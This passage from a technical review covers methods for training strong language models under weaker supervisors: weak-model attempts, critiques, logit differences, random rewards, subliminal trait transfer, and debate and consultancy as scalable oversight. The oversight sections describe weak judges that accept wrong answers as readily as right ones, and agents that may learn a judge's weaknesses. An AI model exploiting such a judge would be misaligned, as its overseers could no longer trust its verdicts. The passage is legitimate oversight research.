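The weaker partner's attempts did harm without the corrections, but with them they were more useful than the same number of extra attempts by the agent itself. Over five runs on one benchmark, HACPO beat ordinary RL by an average of 2.9 points, so the gain seems real, though small.

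Zhang and colleagues explain how the smaller model could help by reporting that it had the higher success rate on 8.4% of problems (627 of 7,424). This is weak evidence that it was better than the agent at any of these problems, because luck could produce the same figure. With eight attempts each, a model that solves a problem 50% of the time will outscore one that solves it 60% of the time in about a quarter of comparisons. The smaller model's wrong attempts may also have helped by giving the agent examples of mistakes to avoid. Either way, HACPO needs the correct answers to determine which attempts to encourage.

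In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) use failures more deliberately. They first train a weak agent on expert demonstrations, then have it attempt each interactive task many times. They group attempts that begin with the same actions into a tree. Where two branches split, the strong agent learns to prefer the one that leads to a better score. This points to the action that made the difference, which comparing two unrelated attempts would not. Ye and colleagues report that the strong agent can outperform a copy trained directly on the expert demonstrations. The method also uses those demonstrations and the environment's scores, so the weak agent is not its only source of training signal.

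### Explanations of known answers

In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) give a small model a question and its solution and have it write an explanation that leads from one to the other. This is easier than solving the problem. They then train other models, including much larger ones, to reproduce the explanations.

The small teacher has 7 billion parameters and learns to explain by RL. A student model of similar size supplies the reward:

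$$r = \Big[\text{avg}\,\log \pi_s + \alpha \min \log \pi_s\Big] - \lambda\Big[\text{avg}\,\text{KL} + \alpha \max \text{KL}\Big]$$

In the first bracket, $\pi_s$ is the probability the student gives to each token of the correct solution after reading the question and the explanation. A good explanation makes the solution easy to predict, but so would one that just repeated the solution, so the second bracket penalises this. At each token of the explanation, it measures how much the teacher's probabilities, which depend on the solution, differ from those of a student that has seen only the question and the explanation so far. Each step must therefore look reasonable to a student that hasn't seen the solution. The minimum and maximum ensure that one very bad step still affects the score noticeably when the other steps are good.

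Cetin and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter student on the explanations and compared it with students trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Scores are averages over two maths benchmarks and one graduate-level science benchmark.

| Source of the training text | 1,000 problems | 17,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.6% | 71.5% |
| 7-billion-parameter teacher | 71.4% | 73.2% |

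The student averaged 53.2% before training. A smaller model's text can evidently improve a larger model a great deal. It is less clear whether that text is better than DeepSeek-R1's, because the two students differ by 1.8 points on the full set of problems, and 1.1 of those points come from one extra problem solved on a 30-problem maths test.

Cetin and colleagues also gave the small teacher the solutions and, before RL, trained it on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had written. After this training but before any RL, they had it write 16 explanations per problem and kept the one with the highest reward. Training 7-billion-parameter students on these explanations gave 90% of the gain that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gave. Some of what the students learned may therefore have come from the stronger model through the weaker one.

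Elicitation probably explains much of the gain as well. The 32-billion-parameter student improved by 18 points when trained on 1,000 explanations and by only two more when trained on 17,000. It is hard to teach a model much new mathematics with 1,000 examples, but they may be enough to show it how to reason at length.

### Copying a change instead of a model

On-policy distillation rewards the agent for matching the teacher's token probabilities, so a weak teacher is a poor target. Yu and colleagues instead build a better target from two small models and the agent itself.

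Their method, W2S-OPD, works with *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. It takes a better small model with logits $z^+$, a worse one with logits $z^-$, and a frozen copy of the agent with logits $z_{\text{base}}$. The constructed teacher's probabilities are

$$\pi_T = \text{softmax}\big(z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big),$$

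where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the difference counts. The agent writes its own attempts and learns to match $\pi_T$ at every token.

For example, suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the agent gives the right one a 60% chance. A small model gave that token a 20% chance before training and gives it 40% now. Copying the small model would lower the agent's probability from 60% to 40%. But training multiplied the small model's odds for the right token by (40/60)/(20/80), or about 2.7. Applying the same change to the agent raises its odds from 1.5 to 4, which is a probability of 80%.

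Copying the change works better here because subtraction removes the weaknesses the two small models share. It doesn't remove flaws the better one acquired in training, and the method assumes that a change that helped a small model will also help a large one.

Yu and colleagues tried three pairs of small models. The agent had 8 billion parameters and averaged 17.0% on four maths competitions before training.

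| Better and worse small models | Their own scores | Agent after training | Outside signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, after and before RL on maths | 48.8%, 14.9% | 51.8% | Correct answers, for the small model's RL |
| 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters | 14.9%, 1.7% | 23.0% | None beyond the questions |
| 4 billion parameters, with a correct and a wrong hint | 14.9% without hints | 18.4% | Reference solutions |

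The largest gain came from a small model that was already much better at maths than the agent. Even with this good teacher, copying the change worked better than copying the model directly, which gave 46.5%.

The pair of ordinary models that differed only in size is more relevant to weak supervision. Both were worse than the agent, and nobody supplied any answers, but the agent gained an average of six points across four competitions. It gained 11.1 points on one competition and an average of 4.4 on the other three, but only 1.2 points on programming. The small models may carry some information from stronger ones, because Qwen3's developers distil the smaller models in this family from much larger ones.

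The hints gave the smallest gain, and part of it may come from revealing the answer. The final answer statement contained 16.4% of the tokens that the hints favoured most strongly, compared with 3.8% of all tokens.

The agent also had a lot of unused ability. It was Qwen3-8B with its extended reasoning mode off, and it averaged 23.6% on the 2024 and 2025 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.7% for the same model on those problems with the mode on. The best agent that Yu and colleagues trained reached 64.5%, and the one trained with the two ordinary small models reached 29.5%. Both gains could therefore come largely from skills the model already had. If so, the small models' token probabilities elicited existing ability, even though the training method was a form of imitation.

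### Amplifying the agent's own updates

W2S-OPD trains an agent to match a fixed target, the constructed teacher, and the agent has nothing more to learn once it does. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps ordinary RL with a verifier and uses a small teacher only to rescale the updates.

From the verifier's score for an attempt, RL computes an update $g_t$ to the agent's logits at each token. The method also computes how RL had changed the small teacher's logits at the same point in the text, and reduces this change to a direction $d_t$, a vector of length one. It then strengthens the part of the update that lies along this direction:

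$$\tilde g_t = g_t + \lambda\,(d_t \cdot g_t)\,d_t$$

With the usual $\lambda = 0.5$, an update of (3, 4) becomes (4.5, 4) whether the direction is (1, 0) or (−1, 0). A teacher with the opposite preferences would therefore have the same effect. The teacher determines only which choices between tokens get larger updates, and the verifier determines which way those updates go. The exception is early in training, when Park and colleagues hold back the amplification of updates that go against the teacher.

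This is very far from copying the teacher. On 101 features of style, such as punctuation and sentence structure, the trained agents' writing was closer to that of an agent trained by RL alone than to the teacher's. Agents trained with ordinary on-policy distillation wrote more like the teacher.

Park and colleagues also compared several ways of using the same 4-billion-parameter teachers to train 8-billion-parameter agents. The scores in the table are averages over one maths competition and two kinds of puzzle, measured at five points during training, so they depend on how fast an agent learned as well as how well it performed at the end. The teachers averaged 44.0% and the untrained agents 13.2%.

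| Use of the small teacher | Correct answers used to train the agent | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (RL alone) | Yes | 45.4% |
| Copying its token probabilities | No | 45.7% |
| Copying its correct solutions | Yes | 48.6% |
| Copying its change during training (W2S-OPD) | No | 49.2% |
| Mixing its attempts into the agent's RL | Yes | 54.2% |
| Amplifying the agent's updates | Yes | 60.8% |

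The ranking is provisional because Park and colleagues ran the rival methods, W2S-OPD and solution mixing, themselves, and kept the settings from the original paper for W2S-OPD. The teachers were weaker than the agents only in size, and started out much better at the tasks. They had already been through RL on the same training problems, which takes extra compute and means that the correct answers also influence the agent's training through the teacher.

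A test with a less trained teacher is better evidence that the teacher doesn't need to be good. That teacher solved only 29% of one kind of logic puzzle. The agent's success rate on those puzzles rose from 11% to about 88%, higher than with RL alone. The agent evidently kept learning from the verifier long after it overtook the teacher.

However, the direction of a teacher's change can be a poor guide. On a puzzle called Color Cube, the small teacher had learned to write much shorter answers during RL. The amplified updates then shortened the agent's answers too, and its accuracy levelled off at 52.5%, below that of RL alone. Park and colleagues raised accuracy to 89.5% by measuring the teacher's change from a later starting point, after its answers had already become short. They noticed the problem because they had a verifier. If W2S-OPD were used without correct answers to check against,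 the agent could pick up the same habit unnoticed.

Amplification also does little for a model that almost never succeeds. A 1.7-billion-parameter agent failed almost every attempt at a logic puzzle, so most updates were zero and its score stayed below 20%. Copying a larger teacher's token probabilities brought the same agent to 40.5%, because those probabilities carry information even when every attempt fails.

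### Training against an earlier version of the agent

The weaker model can also be an earlier checkpoint of the agent. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Driven Learning*, start from ordinary fine-tuning, in which the agent learns to predict worked solutions token by token. Training pushes down each wrong token in proportion to the probability that the agent gives it. Once the agent is fairly sure of the right token, it learns little more. To keep the pressure up, the method mixes in the logits of an earlier, less certain version:

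$$z_{\text{mix}} = \lambda\, z_{\text{agent}} + (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{earlier}}$$

It then trains the mixture to predict the right token, and keeps only the agent afterwards.

Suppose that, of two possible tokens, the agent assigns the right one a probability of 95% and the earlier version assigns it 60%. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture assigns 84% to the right token and 16% to the wrong one. The agent supplies half of the mixture, so the gradient on its own logits is half of that 16%, or about 8%, compared with 5% in ordinary fine-tuning. The earlier version's errors only make the agent learn to separate right from wrong tokens more clearly, and the agent is never trained to copy that version.

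An 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 72.8% on seven maths benchmarks with this method, compared with 66.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and 70.8% with the best alternative. These results come from single runs. The outside signal is strong because the worked solutions come from a dataset of 1.4 million reasoning examples distilled from other models.

Other results from Chen and colleagues cast doubt on their explanation. Their method updates the earlier version along with the agent. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter agent, freezing the earlier version lowered final accuracy on one maths benchmark from 68.8% to 63.2%. In another test, accuracy fell to 48.4%, far lower than with older checkpoints, when they paired the agent with a checkpoint almost identical to it. That mixture should have behaved much like the agent alone, and the method like ordinary fine-tuning, so errors by the weaker version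 can't fully explain the results. And since that version comes from the agent's own training, the results provide little evidence about learning from a separate, weaker supervisor.

### Critiques

Commenting on an answer may be easier than grading it. A critic can usefully write "check the word limit" without knowing whether the answer meets it. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, the critic was as strong as the agent and addressed a judge. Jin and colleagues tested critics that were weaker than the agent and addressed it directly.

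The first test of weak critiques involved no training. The strong model answered a question, the weak model critiqued the answer, and the strong model revised it. For science questions and instruction following, the strong model was Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and the critic was Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion). For maths, the strong model was Qwen3-8B and the critic was Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 40.0% of the problems itself.

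| | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Instructions (IFEval) | Maths (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 50.5% | 61.6% | 71.7% |
| One answer, revised after a critique | 52.0% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| At least one of 16 answers correct | 83.8% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| At least one of 8 revised answers correct | 86.4% | 88.1% | 85.0% |

Only the gain in instruction following is clearly larger than chance would explain. The gain in science is about three questions, and the gain in maths is two problems out of 60.

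A revised answer also takes more computation, since the strong model writes twice and the critic writes once. The last two rows partly correct for this, because 8 revised answers require the strong model to write 16. In those rows, critiques still help with instructions but not with maths. The science result is hard to interpret because the questions are multiple choice with four options, so 8 random guesses would include a correct one 90% of the time. Critiques could raise the figure just by making the model change its answers more often.

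Jin and colleagues did not test whether the strong model would improve as much by critiquing itself, or by revising without a critique, using the same amount of computation. This omission matters most for the instructions, which include requirements that a program can check, such as word counts, because a model might notice a missed requirement by rereading its answer.

One of their own comparisons suggests that revision alone produces much of the gain on instruction tasks. They collected 16 critiques for each task and, where possible, picked one that had led the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. They then reused that critique for all 16 answers. The share of instruction tasks with at least one correct answer was 88.0%, compared with 90.8% when each answer had its own critique and 77.8% with no revision. Most of the gain therefore remained even when they tried to select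 harmful critiques, though many tasks may have had no harmful critique to pick. In science, the same selection removed the whole gain, so the content of the critiques seems to have mattered more there.

### Training on critiques

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to do without the critic. In each round, the agent writes eight answers to a question, the weak model critiques each one, and the agent revises. A filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. For each critique that passes, a frozen copy of the agent reads the critique and serves as the teacher. The agent, which doesn't see the critique, learns to match the teacher's token probabilities along its original answer $y$:

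$$L = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\ \|\ \pi_{\theta}^{\text{frozen}}(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $f$ is the critique. The agent imitates what it would do if it had the critique, so the critic's own ability does not limit how well the agent can perform.

On instruction following, the agent's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still at that level when training ended. The results in science, with a 4-billion-parameter agent and a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, were much weaker. Accuracy on 121 held-out questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% after six rounds, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth. The peak is probably partly luck, because Jin and colleagues identified it using the same questions on which they report accuracy. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in eight attempts varied between 66% and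 77% across rounds, with no steady trend.

The filter also brings the ground truth into the training. Jin and colleagues motivate the method with tasks on which nobody can supply reliable answers, but checking whether a revision is correct requires those answers. The filter can also pass critiques that made no difference. A sensible critique will pass even if the agent would have corrected its answer on a second attempt without it, and some critiques pass even though the original answer was already correct.

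None of the training experiments kept the same filter but changed the source of advice. Having the agent critique its own answers would test whether the weak model contributed anything. Replacing every critique with the same instruction to check the answer would take even less compute, and if that worked as well, the gain would not have come from the weak model's critiques.

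## Control experiments that separate judgement from imitation and elicitation

An agent can improve under a weak evaluator even if the evaluator's judgement contributes nothing, because elicitation alone may raise the agent's score. To isolate the effect of the verdicts, researchers need a second run with the same agent and tasks but uninformative verdicts.

Neither the web-agent experiment nor Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment included such a run. Research on ordinary RL shows how much it could matter.

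### Random and deliberately wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialised maths model, with a series of increasingly poor rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 points |
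| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Wrong answer | The untrained model's most common answer, using only problems where it is wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | Any attempt, with a 50% chance | 21.4 points |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 points |

Coin flips raised the agent's score almost three quarters as much as correct answers did. If a weak evaluator had raised this agent's score by 25 points, about 21 of those points could have come without any judgement by the evaluator.

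Randomly rewarding 0.1%, 30% or 70% of attempts also raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. Giving no rewards changed nothing, as expected.

The wrong-answer reward may have beaten the random one because it still carried some information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the rewarded attempts contained mostly sound reasoning. An attempt also had to state a recognisable answer to be rewarded.

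Other models responded differently. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same family, improved clearly under every reward except the random one. Llama 3 and OLMo2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse under random and wrong rewards, although rewarding correct answers still helped the OLMo2 models. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little from poor rewards on the 2025 AIME, which was held after the model's training data ended. Rewards other than ground truth changed its score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

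### What the random rewards brought out

Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Shao and colleagues got much of the same benefit without training by making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised accuracy to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, whose code was unreliable, from 41.6% to 22.2%.

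Code is only part of the explanation. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from any answer containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers still helped on MATH-500.

It is also unclear why random rewards strengthen a habit, since the weights GRPO gives to random scores average out to zero. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to *clipping*, a rule that limits how far an update can move each token's probability, typically to within 20% of its current value. Once a token's probability has risen by more than that, good scores stop pushing it up but bad scores still push it down. A token with a 90% probability can't rise by 20%, so this imbalance never affects it. Over many updates, the model's common choices become more likely relative to its rare ones.

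Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved with clipping switched off. They also found that random rewards could help a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, though the run became unstable soon afterwards.

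Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because fewer of their wrong attempts receive rewards by accident. Their own formula doesn't support this as an explanation for the gain. If $n_c$ of $G$ attempts are correct, accurate rewards give the correct attempts a total weight, before standardising, of

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G},$$

and random rewards reduce this by exactly the same amount on average. With 12 correct attempts out of 16, both quantities are 3. The correct attempts end up with no average advantage, however strong the model is. The formula can explain why training is steadier for a model that is usually right, but not why the model improves.

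### Memorised problems and low starting scores

A simpler explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, its figures fell to 0% and 2%.

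Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance on them, random rewards had unstable effects with no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined its performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that training with spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

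The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised evaluations of the same models. According to Graphcore Research's summary of *Spurious Rewards*, the paper's starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 49.4%, compared with 64.3% in the other evaluation. From the higher starting point, the gain from random rewards would be about 6.5 points instead of 21.4, and the gain from correct answers about 14.

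*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the first authors, supports this objection. It reports that, without any training, a prompt irrelevant to maths raised the model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Random rewards may have done little more than make up for a bad prompt.

### Random rewards on new problems

Memorisation can't explain every case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated school maths problems and copies of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its training. Each copy went through RL with either correct or random rewards.

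A very early copy of the model gained less than one point from either correct or random rewards. A copy from the end of the main pre-training stage gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones. The developers then began training the model on more carefully chosen data. A copy from early in this stage, which scored 13.5%, gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards.

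The runs behind that average varied widely, and four of the eight ended between 59% and 77.5% and accounted for most of the gain. Across twelve copies from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and exceeded 10 points for only three. A single run with random verdicts is therefore a poor control.

Mao and colleagues also trained an earlier and a later copy on the same attempts with the same random rewards. The later copy gained an average of 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. The quality of the attempts can't explain this difference, so it must come from what each copy could already do.

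The most striking test replaced each maths question in training with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy never went above 23%. Random rewards for answers to meaningless questions can't teach a model maths, so this is very strong evidence that training can bring out an existing ability without any judgement.

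*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, calls the mechanism an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Anyone testing a weak evaluator can still measure the effect without explaining it. A good control would shuffle the evaluator's verdicts among the agent's attempts at each task. This keeps each task's acceptance rate and removes only the information about which attempts were better. A further run that rewards any correctly formatted answer would show whether the evaluator does more than recognise a finished answer.

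### Training with no supervisor

An agent can also judge its own attempts. The simplest method rewards attempts that match the agent's most common answer, and others reward attempts in which it was most confident. If the agent improves as much this way as it does with a weak evaluator, it didn't need the evaluator.

Majority votes worked almost as well as correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they are much less reliable on hard problems. In *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B answered 29,434 maths problems eight times each. Of the 9,218 problems where at most six answers agreed, 28% had no answer with at least half the votes. On the other 72%, the most common answer was wrong 31% of the time.

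The paper's own method has the model write easier, related problems and keeps those the model answers consistently. A frozen copy of the model, acting as the teacher, reads the model's solutions to these easier problems with the final answers removed. The model being trained sees only the original problem and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on its own attempt. The table shows average gains on five maths benchmarks with the models' extended reasoning switched off.

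| Training signal | Correct answers or solutions used | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on correct answers | Yes | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| RL on majority votes | No | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| RL on confidence (two methods) | No | 1.5 and 1.0 | −0.6 and −0.1 |
| Teacher that sees a correct solution | Yes | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Teacher that sees a majority-vote solution | No | 8.5 | 10.7 |
| Teacher that sees easier problems | No | 13.2 | 22.7 |

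All these gains are somewhat inflated because each method reports its best checkpoint on each benchmark. The comparison with the teacher that had correct solutions is also uneven. The method with easier problems trained on attempts of up to 4,096 tokens, while the published results for that teacher used attempts of 1,024 tokens, many of which ended before reaching an answer.

Still, Qwen3-8B gained 22.7 points with no outside supervisor, rising from 43.6% to 66.3%, which is hard to explain except as elicitation. The untrained model already scored 76.1% with extended reasoning switched on. Seeing the easier problems didn't make the teacher better at solving the original ones, so the agent wasn't learning from better solutions. Researchers who train one of these models under a weak judge, with extended reasoning off, could easily mistake such a gain for an effect of the judge.

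### Sharpening and new ability

Pass@k can distinguish sharpening from the ability to solve new problems. Suppose a test has two problems, and the agent solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%. The agent is more reliable but can solve fewer problems. If it had instead begun to solve a problem it could never solve before, pass@256 would have risen.

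The measure can err in both directions. An agent that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 12% chance of solving it at least once in 128, so the measure can miss a rare ability. With very many attempts, an agent may also guess the right answer, especially if it is a small whole number.

The dispute over what RL adds centres on a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises the study as finding that standard RL often raised pass@1 without raising pass@k for large $k$, and sometimes lowered pass@k, because concentrating on common answers can eliminate rare correct ones.

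Some later evidence supports this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got right only after RL. The original model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts, but it already succeeded in 23.5% of attempts on average, so these problems were a weak test of whether RL can add something new. The study also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning, on top of a much larger effect from formatting.

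*ProRL* (2025), however, argues that prolonged RL does expand what a model can solve. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), subtitled "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make", addresses the same dispute. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that RL can go beyond the original model if something outside the model first makes hard problems learnable. A weak task proposer could fill that role, and the rise in pass@32 with SOAR's self-written questions is some evidence that it can.

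Results on the clean arithmetic problems that Wu and colleagues generated also suggest that accurate rewards can do more than sharpen existing abilities. Each attempt earned a score between 0 and 1 depending on how close its answer was to the correct one. After training on accurate scores, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher on average than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Training with random rewards didn't achieve this, and neither did training Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on accurate scores. Beating the best of only 16 attempts is weak evidence of a new ability.

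Imitating a stronger model can also mostly sharpen abilities the student already has, rather than add new ones. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) used on-policy distillation to train Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters under an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Across all 27 combinations of three student models, three training set-ups and three maths benchmarks, the trained student's pass@1 stayed below the share of problems it could solve in 32 or 48 attempts before training.

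That comparison is easy to pass because it compares one attempt with dozens. The change in pass@k is more informative. For the 4-billion-parameter student without extended reasoning, average pass@1 rose from 42.7% to 54.9%, while pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts, rose only from 73.6% to 79.1%. Problems that a student had never solved before training accounted for at most an eighth of the gain in pass@1.

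There were exceptions. With extended reasoning, the same student went from solving 12 of the 2026 AIME problems (40%) in 48 attempts to solving 21 (70%). The smallest student also solved many more school maths problems, but mainly because it learned to write its answer down. These results may not apply to students that copy a teacher's complete solutions.

A flat pass@k therefore doesn't show that the evaluator's judgement was useless. Accurate verdicts, random verdicts and a strong teacher can all make an agent more consistent without enabling it to solve new problems, so we can't use pass@k alone to identify which of them caused the improvement.

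### Hidden imitation

An evaluator that gives only scores might still pass on some of its own traits. The concern comes from *subliminal learning*, an effect first reported in 2025. A student model trained on a teacher model's number lists or code picked up the teacher's traits, such as a favourite animal, even after researchers filtered out any reference to them. Earlier studies found that the effect depends on the two models sharing an origin or having similar internal structure.

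Traits can also pass through preferences and scores, as the experiments with animal-loving judges showed. Kim and Choi found that when the agent wrote made-up words, the judge favoured those that shared letters with the name of its favourite animal. For number lists, the judge's preference showed up in the size of the numbers. These small preferences nudged the agent towards the animal.

To test whether the scores caused the transfer, Kim and Choi had two judges with different favourite animals score the same attempts. They trained the agent on the average of the two scores, which removed only the difference between the judges. The agent's behaviour changed as much overall as before, but the transfer disappeared in both settings they tried. In another test, replacing the scores with rankings made no detectable difference, so the judge doesn't need to give precise scores.

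A typical effect changed the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%. When Kim and Choi sampled the agent's answers, they found a shift in its choice of animal in only two of the combinations they sampled, and neither result was convincing after they corrected for the number of tests. Like judges from other families, 8-billion-parameter judges from the agent's own family produced no detectable transfer when the agent had 1 to 2 billion parameters.

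Less benign traits also transferred, though inconsistently. Kim and Choi used judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, in twelve combinations of trait, agent and type of text. After 80 training steps, the agent had moved towards the judge's trait in four combinations and away from it in two.

Magistrali and colleagues leave tests between different model architectures to future work. A limited literature search found no test of whether a proposer's traits pass to the agent through the tasks it proposes. Traits should pass less strongly this way than when a model copies a teacher's text, because RL updates the agent on its own attempts and not on the wording of the task. But a proposer with an unusual interest could choose tasks that encourage the same interest in the agent. Testing this would take two proposers that differ in only one trait, and an agent trained on each proposer's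 tasks with the same ground-truth reward.

Hidden imitation is especially unlikely to explain the gain in the web-agent experiment, because the agent and both its supervisors came from different model families.

### Comparisons that distinguish the explanations

No single comparison can separate all three explanations. For example, a stronger supervisor may give more accurate verdicts and also have more skill for the agent to copy. The predictions below are for an agent that receives tasks and verdicts from a weaker model, so "imitation" means hidden imitation unless otherwise noted in the table.

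| Comparison | If judgement causes the gain | If imitation causes it | If elicitation causes it | Which main studies ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | The gain disappears | The gain disappears | Much of the gain remains | *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, for programming; not Zhou and colleagues or Kenton and colleagues |
| Ground-truth reward | The agent gains more, because selection is more accurate | The agent stops picking up the supervisor's traits and skills | The gain is about the same | Kenton and colleagues; Wang; Burns and colleagues, for labels; not Zhou and colleagues |
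| Stronger supervisor | The agent gains more only if the verdicts are more accurate | The gain follows the supervisor's own skill at the task | The gain is about the same | Zhou and colleagues; Wang, with several judges |
| Supervisor from another family | No change if its verdicts are equally accurate | The gain shrinks or disappears | No change | Wang, with Llama and OLMo judges; Zhou and colleagues changed family and strength together; neither matched the judges' accuracy |
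| Proposer and evaluator swapped separately | The gain follows the evaluator | The gain follows the model whose traits the agent picks up | Neither swap matters much | Not Zhou and colleagues; Fan and colleagues changed the size of the proposer |
| Pass@k before and after | Pass@1 rises; pass@k for large $k$ may rise if what the agent learns carries over to harder problems | Pass@k for large $k$ rises if the agent copies solutions it could not find, which requires more than verdicts | Pass@1 rises; pass@k for large $k$ stays level or falls | Sundaram and colleagues, up to 32 attempts; Song and colleagues, for models judging themselves |

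## Tests of weak judges overseeing stronger models

A training experiment measures both how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones and how the agent changes in response. Many studies of *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising systems whose work one cannot fully check, measure only the judge's accuracy. A weaker model judges a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model is not trained on the verdicts. These tests take little enough compute to cover many models and tasks. But because the stronger model has had no chance to learn the judge's weaknesses, the results describe a judge at the start of training, before its false positive rate begins to rise.

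### Consultancy and debate

In *consultancy*, one model argues for an answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers. Researchers often assign the consultant its answer at random, so it argues for a wrong answer half the time. This makes consultancy an easy baseline for debate to beat. In *open consultancy*, the model argues for the answer it would choose itself, which is closer to ordinary training, where the judge sees an agent defending its own work.

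*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) compared these methods on nine sets of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the arguments, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy with assigned answers on every set.

The results are less encouraging when debate is compared with a judge answering the question alone. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except the weakest, partly because the debaters could quote from the article. On text questions where everyone had the same information, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B did better alone.

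The most important result for training is that judges in open consultancy believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. On the text questions without an article, the consultant chose the right answer 84% of the time, so a judge that always agreed with it would be 84% accurate. But training the consultant on that judge's decisions would teach it nothing, because the judge would accept right and wrong answers at the same rate. In open debate, where a second model opposed the chosen answer, judges caught wrong answers much more often but also rejected more right ones. Their overall accuracy was no higher than in open consultancy, so comparing accuracy alone would miss the advantage of debate.

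### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate works if nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model proposes a solution and argues for it. A second copy of that model serves as a critic, which may agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judges the solution. The baseline, open consultancy, has no critic. The tasks are 976 programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

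They score judges by *macro-F1*, which penalises a judge for favouring one verdict. For each verdict, let TP be the number of times the judge gave it correctly, FP the number of times it gave it wrongly, and FN the number of times it should have given it but didn't. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

and macro-F1 is the average of the scores for "right" and "wrong". Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts everything is 60% accurate, but its F1 is 0.75 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 0.375. A judge that accepts 48 of the right solutions and 16 of the wrong ones has a macro-F1 of 0.70.

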